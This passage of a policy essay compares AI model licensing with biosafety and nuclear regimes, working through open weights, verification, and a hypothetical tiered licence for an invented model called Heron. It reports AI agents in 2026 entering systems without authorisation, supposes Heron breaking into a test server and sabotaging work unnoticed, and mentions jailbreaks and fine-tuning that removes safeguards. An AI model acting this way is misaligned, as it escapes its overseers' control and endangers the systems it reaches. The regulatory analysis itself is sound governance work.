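Nuclear secrets also got out. Hatz recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's work on Soviet spying in the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not keep the key ideas of AI from rivals for long. But a bomb design is of little use without fissile material, which stayed scarce. Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Training takes enormous computation and running the finished model takes far less, so anyone with moderate skill who obtains the weights can skip the step that compute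 rules control. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds AI similar to nuclear technology in its consequences, but it also makes an exception for how easily models spread.

Many developers publish their weights on purpose. In a July 2026 letter, described in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to prohibit this, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They have a case, since one company investigating a break-in turned to open models after the safeguards on closed ones mistook its work for an attack. But a developer that publishes weights gives up control of them, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help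 only at the right chokepoints. American law may add a difficulty that uranium regulators don't face. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections in case they do.

A more basic objection is that containment defeats the purpose of a model. A BSL-4 laboratory does not supply Ebola virus to the public, whereas a developer trains a model so that millions of people can use it.

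Still, nuclear regulators also deal with materials that have to leave the factory. Reactor fuel goes to power stations and cobalt-60 goes to hospitals, and each recipient needs permission to hold the material. AI rules mostly lack this control over recipients. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company frameworks and compute thresholds set out what developers should do as models improve, but include little on who may obtain the resulting capabilities.

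A closed model is more contained than it seems, because customers receive its answers while the weights stay on the company's servers, much as a clinical laboratory sends out results and keeps the samples. Anthropic ran Claude itself, so it could find accounts that had used the model in ways that might support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported them, according to CBS News. Nobody would have been monitoring a downloaded model. Containment is imperfect even for closed models, because in 2026 AI agents under test reached outside systems that their developers had not authorised them to enter.

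### Controls that people know to work

The filter in a biosafety cabinet traps newly discovered viruses as well as known ones because it catches particles regardless of what they contain. Fences and guards also work whatever a thief wants to steal. Regulators can therefore specify the controls for a tier before they know everything that will go into it.

Most safeguards inside an AI model come from training, and further training can remove them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have developed ways to make open-weight models resist such tampering, but other researchers have reversed them by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on fewer than 100 examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards, and concludes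 that protections can at best make such changes onerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data may also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

Closed models have outer defences, such as filters and account bans, that a user can't delete. Collman and colleagues were unimpressed by these in early 2025, when protections against jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model out of its restrictions) tended to fail within days or minutes of a release. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards shortly afterwards. A company can repair a filter that runs on its own servers and have testers attack it thousands of times before release, whereas the guards at a nuclear site face only a few mock raids a year. In this respect, the evidence that an AI control works could eventually be better than the evidence that a fence works, though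 it will only cover attacks that somebody has already tried.

Early biosafety is a partial precedent for acting on weak evidence, since NIH wrote its 1976 rules for spliced DNA before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. But the cabinets and airlocks had already been shown to work against real diseases. The AI measure most like a proven control may be filtering dangerous topics out of the data before pre-training, so that anyone who steals the model gets one that never learned them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that this resists misuse better than later training does. Like using a weakened strain in a lab, filtering would reduce the hazard itself rather than strengthen its containment.

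The people who apply the controls also have different incentives. Manheim observes that scientists generally accept laboratory precautions because their own safety depends on them. For example, a scientist who handles tuberculosis outside a biosafety cabinet may catch it. An AI engineer who skips a safety test is in no more danger than anyone else and may ship the product sooner, so AI rules would need more outside enforcement than laboratory rules do.

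### Checking from outside

Nuclear materials are easier to verify than microbes. Uranium and plutonium give off characteristic radiation, so an inspector with the right instrument can check what is in a container without relying on the operator's word. Sequencing can identify which species a laboratory holds, but local committees still judge which biosafety level to apply.

Chips give off no such signal, so officials can't detect them at a border in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that every compute regime it examined, including those of the EU and the United States, relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check whether those figures were accurate or whether a company had disclosed all its training runs. A developer could also stay under a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one,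 known as distillation, or by splitting a run across reporting boundaries.

A second set of records can expose false figures, as social security files did for French headcounts. For AI, such records include chip sales, electricity use and cloud contracts. Sastry and colleagues think the chip trade may be easier to monitor than the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip-making depend on a single company. In a study of arms control that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker concludes that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided that inspectors focus on chips and someone develops the methods in time.

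This would verify computation. To verify a capability, outsiders need the developer to give them the model, including a version that does not refuse requests, and the tools that bring out its best performance. An inspector weighing nuclear material needs much less help.

AI developers also lack some of the facts that determine a model's risk. In *Risk Tiers*, the report of an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's threat depends on the skills of the people who might misuse it and on the defences they would meet. Governments are better placed than companies to survey hostile groups, so Caputo and colleagues want them to contribute that part of the assessment. They also think that the public and its governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. Biosafety committees give the surrounding community a small say in such decisions through their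 outside members, whereas most AI companies set their own thresholds.

### Correcting a mistake in time

Some errors in biosafety and nuclear security can be corrected. A laboratory that has chosen too low a level can quickly raise it. After the anthrax mistake of 2014, CDC offered staff antibiotics and nobody fell ill. Inventories can reveal stolen plutonium while there is still time to look for it. But in the worst cases these remedies fail. Nobody can recall a virus that spreads easily between people once it has escaped the laboratory, so AI is not the only field with irreversible errors.

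AI is unusual in that a developer can make such an error deliberately, as a routine business decision. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes releasing open weights as giving permanent, widely distributed access to whatever the model can do. It proposes that developers release models in stages as the evidence of safety allows, and withhold entirely any model they cannot release safely.

Closed models are easier to correct. In June 2026 the US government placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) also reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to customers whom the government approved one by one. The episode shows that withdrawal is possible, but also that there was little procedure for it. The order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department and the request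 to OpenAI from the White House, and companies were unsure who was in charge.

The difference in reversibility should change how much doubt a regulator tolerates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous ability does the same expected damage in every month that criminals can use it. If the developer of a closed model discovers the ability after three months and shuts off access, the damage lasts three months. If the weights are public, it lasts until the ability no longer matters, say five years. For the same expected harm, the chance that the tests missed something must be

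60 / 3 = 20

times smaller for the open model. A regulator who would accept a 5% chance for a closed model should accept only 0.25% for an open one.

The calculation changes if a rival would have published an equally capable model a year later anyway. The first release then adds only twelve months of exposure, the ratio falls to four, and the tolerable chance rises to 1.25%. Every developer can make this argument about the next one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. It adds that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model came within 1.2 percentage points of its frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. So if a regulator discovers that a closed model belongs in a higher tier, moving it there may lose most of its value within a year. A laboratory's choice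 of biosafety level keeps its value, because its virus is no safer if a careless laboratory elsewhere holds the same one.

A model may also need a new tier long after release. Caputo and colleagues recommend a fresh assessment when someone discovers a new jailbreak, when new software extends what old models can do, or when a skilled hostile group appears. The developer of a closed model can respond to a higher tier after release, but reclassifying an open-weight model doesn't change the copies already in circulation, so precautions have to come before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that open-weight models need a different margin of safety for this reason, and that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for them.

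### What to do with a partial match

Closed AI models meet the six premises imperfectly, and open models fail the third and sixth outright. Whether this makes the biosafety and nuclear regimes a bad guide for AI regulation depends on what people want from them.

Manheim finds the differences between AI risk and biorisk more compelling than the similarities. Besides AI's wider range of targets, he stresses that biology has treaties, established bodies to receive reports of disease and tested laboratory standards, whereas AI had few equivalents in 2024. The point about institutions is now partly out of date, since company frameworks form part of the basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That point is also weaker evidence against the comparison than the range of targets, because governments can build institutions but can't change what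 AI could target. Manheim still accepts comparison as an analytic tool and does not consider the differences sufficient reason to reject parallel methods.

Hatz goes further and argues that the differences are part of what makes the nuclear comparison useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The writers she reviews use the comparison in three ways that do not require AI to resemble uranium closely. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence. They look for warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which Moscow saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And they cite bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered such measures before.

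That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't save the six-premise argument. Hatz says that transferring a policy directly would require a closer similarity than her three uses do. Her sample also favours optimists, since she left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely or making recommendations for AI. The most relevant works for licensing are the small group on domestic safety rules, which she finds "quite optimistic". They draw on nuclear power and aviation to recommend a single outside regulator, incident reports, and "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its risks are below a set limit. These measures all require someone who can judge the evidence, but not a stable unit like the gram.

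Collman and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet produce evidence good enough to judge. They object less to the comparison than to the practices of AI companies, which compare badly with those of mature industries. Mature industries, they write, assume that they have missed something important, and NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. AI companies treat a test result as the model's true ability, and none of the five frameworks gave any probabilities. They want each company to estimate its total risk, how often its tests miss a danger, and how much risk it is willing to leave in place.

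Koessler and colleagues would answer that such estimates are still too unreliable to decide anything alone. Collman and colleagues accept that the numbers would be guesses, but reply that an honest assessment would report wide uncertainty, which is a reason for caution. The two sides disagree less about measurement than about stakes. The MIRI writers believe that superhuman AI would probably end in disaster, so for them a framework that deals with almost all catastrophic threats has still failed. Someone who expects bounded harms, even ones as large as a pandemic, can accept tiers that are often wrong and improve with use, as the biological and nuclear ones did. The frameworks that the MIRI writers criticised date from early 2025 or before, and companies have rewritten several since. The use of numbers has changed little, however, as the unquantified "somewhat likely" in Anthropic's August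 2026 report shows.

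## How the borrowed features would work in an AI licence

In 2026 the United States government began deciding which AI models companies could release, although it had no licensing law. In June it imposed restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, soon after an executive order that expressly did not authorise mandatory licences. Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the result as licensing in all but name. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models and declined to publish it.

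According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order also told security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies under it. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but companies can't plan for the threshold without knowing what it is.

### Proposals for a published regime

Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model's assessed risk should determine how its developer could release it, but they did not draw up tiers. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapted the process American regulators use to certify aircraft types. Any model above a high computation threshold would need authorisation before training. The regulator would then write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. This design needs no tiers because it has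 a single threshold and sets requirements for each model individually. Its main weakness, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges, is that nobody yet knows which requirements would guarantee safety or which experiments would show that a model meets them.

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, contains a full set of tiers. A system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

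| Tier | Trigger | To train | To deploy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One | Nothing | Safety audit by national authorities |
| RT2 | Two | Registration | Approved estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| RT3 | All three | Approval of a safety plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specification |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

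The Institute put OpenAI's o3 in RT2. Today's agents can work alone for hours and match experts in many fields, so they would probably belong in RT3. No one can produce the proof RT3 requires for a large neural network, so the tier would work as a ban. The count is also a poor guide to the kind of danger, since a self-driving car and a protein-folding program both score one.

Most American proposals of 2026 sort developers, mainly by money. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, sets different duties for two size classes. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a handful of companies and hold them all to federal standards. Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill based on its own policy framework, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*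 (2026) summarises both.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Who checks their precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10²⁶ operations; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | An independent auditor, for compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | The same computation; over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also a licensed private verifier, for adequacy |
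| ARI | At least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training in the past year | Government examiners, with accredited firms joining later if enough exist |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Very large models, and either more than $500 million a year earned from AI or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |

The FRONTIER Act counts a laboratory as large only if it has both high revenue and high spending, so one that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would not qualify. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory because either figure is enough. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, although more efficient training makes cheaper models more dangerous over time. ARI would have the regulator adjust the computation threshold as it becomes outdated, and would not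 let safety standards fall below a level already set.

### An application before training

To see how tiers based on hazard would work, imagine a developer called Larkfield that has earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI over three years. It plans a model called Heron, with 8 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act counts both stages, so the total is

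8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶,

which is just above the bill's threshold. Larkfield would be a large developer but not a very large one, and no licensed verifier would have to judge whether its precautions were adequate, however dangerous Heron turned out to be.

Under a licence tiered by hazard, Larkfield would apply before training and forecast what Heron will be able to do. Caputo and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to assign a preliminary tier, because some precautions can't wait for test results. A thief can steal a half-trained model, for example, so the weights need protection from the first day. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which argues that approval rules for AI would be lawful, would go further and require a safety case for a model's release before development starts. Larkfield could not honestly write one that early, because it could argue only that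 the training would be safe.

The regulator needs to check the forecast against inputs it can examine, such as computation and training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort biological data into levels by how much they would contribute to dangerous abilities, and propose technical restrictions for each level. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. If Larkfield excluded data in the most dangerous levels from Heron's training, it would have a reason to ask for a lower preliminary tier in biology, and an inspector could check the training files.

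Larkfield would still gain from forecasting too low, since a lower tier means cheaper security during training. The regulator could require tests at fixed points in the training run and move Heron to a higher tier as soon as it exceeded its forecast. It could also keep a record of each company's past forecasts, and trust a company's new forecasts less if its past ones were usually too low.

### Three ratings for one model

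Nuclear regulators write separate rules for theft and sabotage because one scale can't describe both. Larkfield's licence would likewise give Heron separate ratings for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. (ARI's plan has five domains, including manipulation and automated AI research.) Suppose each domain has three tiers. Tier 1 means the model has no serious dangerous ability. Tier 2 means it can give real help to people with ordinary skills or, for loss of control, could plausibly sabotage the work it does. Tier 3 means it can replace scarce experts or, for loss of control, carry out sabotage that nobody would notice. When training ends, the results are as follows.

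| Domain | Evidence | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Clear help with several steps; unclear whether it can replace a specialist | 3, provisional |
| Cybersecurity | Exploits known kinds of flaw; fails against well-protected systems | 2 |
| Loss of control | Works on Larkfield's code with wide access; weak at hiding what it does | 2 |

Larkfield has to run tests in all three domains and give the regulator a version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests. The regulator has to employ experts in three unrelated fields, which will be hard if the companies pay more.

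Separate ratings can miss dangers that involve two domains. A criminal might use Heron's cyber skills to get past a DNA seller's screening system, and its biology skills to decide what to order. AI regulators would need a step like NIH's review of combined effects in mixed organisms. Larkfield might also report a worrying result under the heading where it hurts the company least. If Heron breaks out of a test environment, for instance, the company could present this as an ordinary cyber skill instead of a warning about control.

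Loss of control is harder to rate than the other two because it depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. In Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, the threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and what sensitive assets it can reach. Heron's rating could therefore rise when Larkfield lets it edit the code that trains its successor, even though the model hasn't changed. Biosafety rates the microbe and the procedure separately, but this rating has to cover the model and its use together.

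### Safeguards chosen by use

A biosafety committee sets precautions for a particular experiment, and Heron's licence would set them for each way of using Heron. Suppose Larkfield offers Heron to the public, to a group of vaccine researchers and to its own engineers. For the public, tier 3 in biology would mean filters that block detailed help with pathogens. The vaccine researchers would get most of that help after identity checks, and Larkfield would log their requests. Larkfield's engineers would work under internal controls. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls that even a company's chief executive would struggle to get round.

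*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* suggests that rules on who may use a capability could rely on the thresholds and tests developers already apply to models, which would spare Larkfield a second set of tests. The regulator would still have to approve the categories of user and check that each user belongs in theirs.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of attaching safeguards to a tier. A regulator can set a limit on risk and let the company choose the cheapest measures that meet it, or require particular measures whatever they cost. They think required measures may suit a young field better, especially if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk, and they give weight security as an example of a measure to require. This approach suits Heron well. A thief gets the whole model regardless of which customers it was meant for, so weight security should follow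 the highest of its three ratings. Larkfield could choose the other safeguards use by use.

The list of trusted users is the weak point. Each approved customer brings in revenue, so Larkfield has a reason to define "researcher" broadly. A customer may also build a product on Heron and resell it to people nobody has checked. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes a separate licence for companies that build applications on an approved model. Under its proposal, the regulator would automatically approve an application that brings no significant gain in capability. A reseller that adds nothing to Heron's capabilities would pass that test even if it sold access to people nobody has checked.

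### The provisional tier and the petition to leave it

Heron is provisionally in tier 3 for biology because its tests could not settle the question. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, so that a model close to a boundary goes into the higher tier, with wider buffers where measurement is less accurate. A regulator could link the buffer to the number of tests. Suppose tier 3 starts at a success rate of 80% on a set of biology tasks, and Heron completes 35 of 50, or 70%. The standard error is

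√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

With a buffer of two standard errors, any score above 67% counts as tier 3, so Heron falls in that tier. If Larkfield runs 200 tasks and Heron again completes 70%, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points, the buffer starts at 73.5%, and Heron is no longer in tier 3. The company therefore has a reason to test more. But the buffer covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for a test team failing to bring out Heron's best performance, which is probably the larger error.

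To move down, Larkfield would petition an outside body, as laboratories petition NIH. It would submit the longer test and the results of outside experts who had tried to retrain Heron for the task. The regulator could rely on private verifiers to examine this evidence, but the choice of verifier matters a great deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a verifier wrongly clears one dangerous model in five. If Larkfield can quietly consult four of them and submit the most favourable report, its chance of getting a dangerous model cleared is

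1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

If the regulator assigns another verifier and requires both to agree, the chance falls to 0.59 × 0.2, or about 12%, provided the verifiers' mistakes are independent. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer picks one verifier for each domain and the government assigns the other. The verifiers would check only whether a company follows its framework, and the government would judge whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act leaves that judgment to private verifiers, but a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. This rule would give verifiers a reason to be strict.

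The petition may take too long to be useful. Anthropic published the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about two months apart. A company releasing models at that pace would have replaced Heron before it got an answer if the regulator took the 90 days allowed for reviews of dangerous biology. A petition could instead cover a family of similar models, much as Anthropic's policy allows a single analysis for a broad category. Any model in the family that scored higher on the tests than the one the regulator examined would need its own petition.

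An expiry date on the provisional tier would guard against delay, because the regulator would have to renew the tier and give reasons. NIH's interim classification of SARS-CoV-2 had no expiry date. Automatically granting any petition the regulator had not answered by the deadline would be a worse safeguard, since systems could move to lower tiers just because the regulator was short of staff.

### An update that changes the rating

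Suppose the biology petition succeeds and Heron moves to tier 2. The following spring, Larkfield fine-tunes it on programming tasks and adds a tool that lets it run code unattended for days. Unlike nuclear companies changing their security plans, Larkfield should not be free to judge for itself whether the change matters, because nobody can tell whether a new tool increases a model's abilities without testing it.

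The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But a developer would have to assess the risk to know whether a change needs a new assessment. The bill gives officials 180 days to write clearer criteria, which could list facts that anyone can check, such as a new kind of tool, a longer period of unattended work, or a new option for customers to fine-tune the model.

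Larkfield could avoid any such list by dividing one large update into ten small ones. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it examined, rather than with the previous release. Tools that Larkfield doesn't make are harder to deal with. Customers may connect Heron to somebody else's software, so the tests should include the best publicly available tools, and the regulator should repeat the tests when those tools improve. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping old models and testing one from each group, which would keep the work manageable.

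During the review, Heron finds an unknown flaw in a well-protected test server and uses it to get in. It may have reached tier 3 in cybersecurity. Like a virologist whose federally funded project may have become dangerous, Larkfield would have to stop at once and report within 24 hours. It could switch off the new tool and leave the rest of Heron running, which would be much less disruptive than withdrawing the model. The regulator would have to reply quickly, and the tool would stay off until Larkfield had the tier 3 safeguards in place or had shown that the result was a fluke.

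As with dangerous biology, a company can avoid the duty to report a danger by not testing for it. The licence should therefore prescribe the tests and punish a late report much more heavily than an early one that turns out to be wrong. A regulator can also abuse the power to halt work. ARI wants development or deployment to stop while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, so an official could block a product by prolonging the dispute. ARI's proposed emergency orders, however, would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

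The proposals differ most over who may stop a model and on what evidence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 plan can't block a release, while Anthropic's framework from the same month lets the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Anthropic's later draft bill is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

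Heron's break-in would probably not meet that standard, because it happened on a test server and threatened nobody. Under a tiered licence, the regulator would only have to show that Heron might belong in a higher tier, which is much easier to do in a few days than proving that a disaster was near.

### One total for everything Larkfield sells

Larkfield might have several products that are each acceptable alone, so its licence could add up fractions of a limit, as European rules do for chemical sites. Suppose the regulator limits the yearly chance that Larkfield's models contribute to a catastrophe, and the company's estimates come to three-tenths of the limit for the public version of Heron, half for the vaccine researchers' version and four-tenths for a smaller model that it sells to businesses. The total is

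0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.2,

so Larkfield has to tighten the safeguards on at least one of them.

Larkfield has to produce these estimates and the regulator has to judge them, both with little guidance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for AI defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The FRONTIER Act treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Under that test, a very dangerous model could be allowed if it was useful enough, and Larkfield's products could each pass while their combined risk kept growing.

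A cruder total would be easier to enforce. The regulator could cap the number of accounts, across all of Larkfield's products, for which the company has relaxed its biology filters. An inspector can check that number much as one checks grams of plutonium, and Larkfield can't lower it by changing an assumption. The count is a poor measure of the danger, though, since one careless customer may pose more risk than a thousand careful ones.

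The company could still try to divide its products among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by adding affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's. But limits on individual companies do not cap the total risk for the country. If ten developers each used their full allowance, the public would bear ten times the risk the regulator accepted for one. Caputo and colleagues want common methods of assessment partly so that governments can see the combined risk.

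### The same developer under a uniform licence

A uniform licence would impose the same duties on every developer it covered. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Under a uniform licence, Larkfield would not need three ratings, a petition or an argument about its update, because none of these would affect its duties.

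The regulator would have to decide how demanding those duties should be. Suppose tier 2 safeguards cost Larkfield $10 million a year in each domain and tier 3 safeguards cost $40 million. The tiered licence adds $15 million a year for testing, petitions and reviews, while a uniform licence adds $5 million a year for basic checks. The tiered licence costs $75 million a year at first, $45 million after Heron moves down in biology, and $75 million again when it moves up in cybersecurity.

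| | Tiered licence | Uniform, all at tier 3 | Uniform, all at tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $45 million to $75 million | $125 million | $35 million |
| Speed | Slower: three sets of tests, a petition and a review of each major update | One approval | One approval |
| Legal certainty | Duties change with the evidence | Duties known in advance | Duties known in advance |
| Safeguards at the wrong level | Possible in any domain, usually too strict | Too strict wherever Heron is in tier 2 | Too weak wherever Heron is in tier 3 |

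The tiered licence offers more chances to make a mistake. If the regulator puts Heron in the wrong tier 10% of the time in each domain, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rating is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

With provisional tiers, most wrong ratings are too high rather than too low. If 2% of ratings are too low, the chance that at least one of Heron's three ratings gives it too little protection is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. A uniform licence has no tiers to get wrong, but one set at tier 2 would certainly protect Heron too little after its update.

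A uniform licence at tier 3 avoids that problem but has drawbacks, and legislators may not be willing to pass one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026. The strictest bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. A uniform licence would probably end up with similarly light duties. With tiers, legislators could vote for heavy duties that apply only to the models that warrant them.

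Larkfield would have less legal certainty under tiers. It might promise a customer a product in March and have to restrict it in April. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who makes the opposite complaint about the EU's AI Act, that its risk categories are fixed in advance and inflexible. He also objects that companies mostly certify themselves. A regulator can't avoid both uncertainty and inflexibility, because a tier that follows the evidence has to be able to change. But it can publish its criteria, deadlines and past decisions, so that Larkfield knows what would move Heron to another tier and how long a decision will take. The American system of 2026 gives companies neither fixed duties nor published criteria.

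Sorting licensees into tiers is worthwhile only if they differ. A law that covered three or four companies, all with models in the top tier for cybersecurity and biology, would gain little from it. Differences between domains and uses would remain, though, and Heron's case shows how much they can matter for one company. A law could also combine the two kinds of licence, giving every licensee the same duties to protect weights, report incidents and admit inspectors, while basing the safeguards that affect customers on the ratings. A regulator could introduce those ratings one domain at a time, starting with cybersecurity, where testers can demonstrate a working attack without harming anyone.
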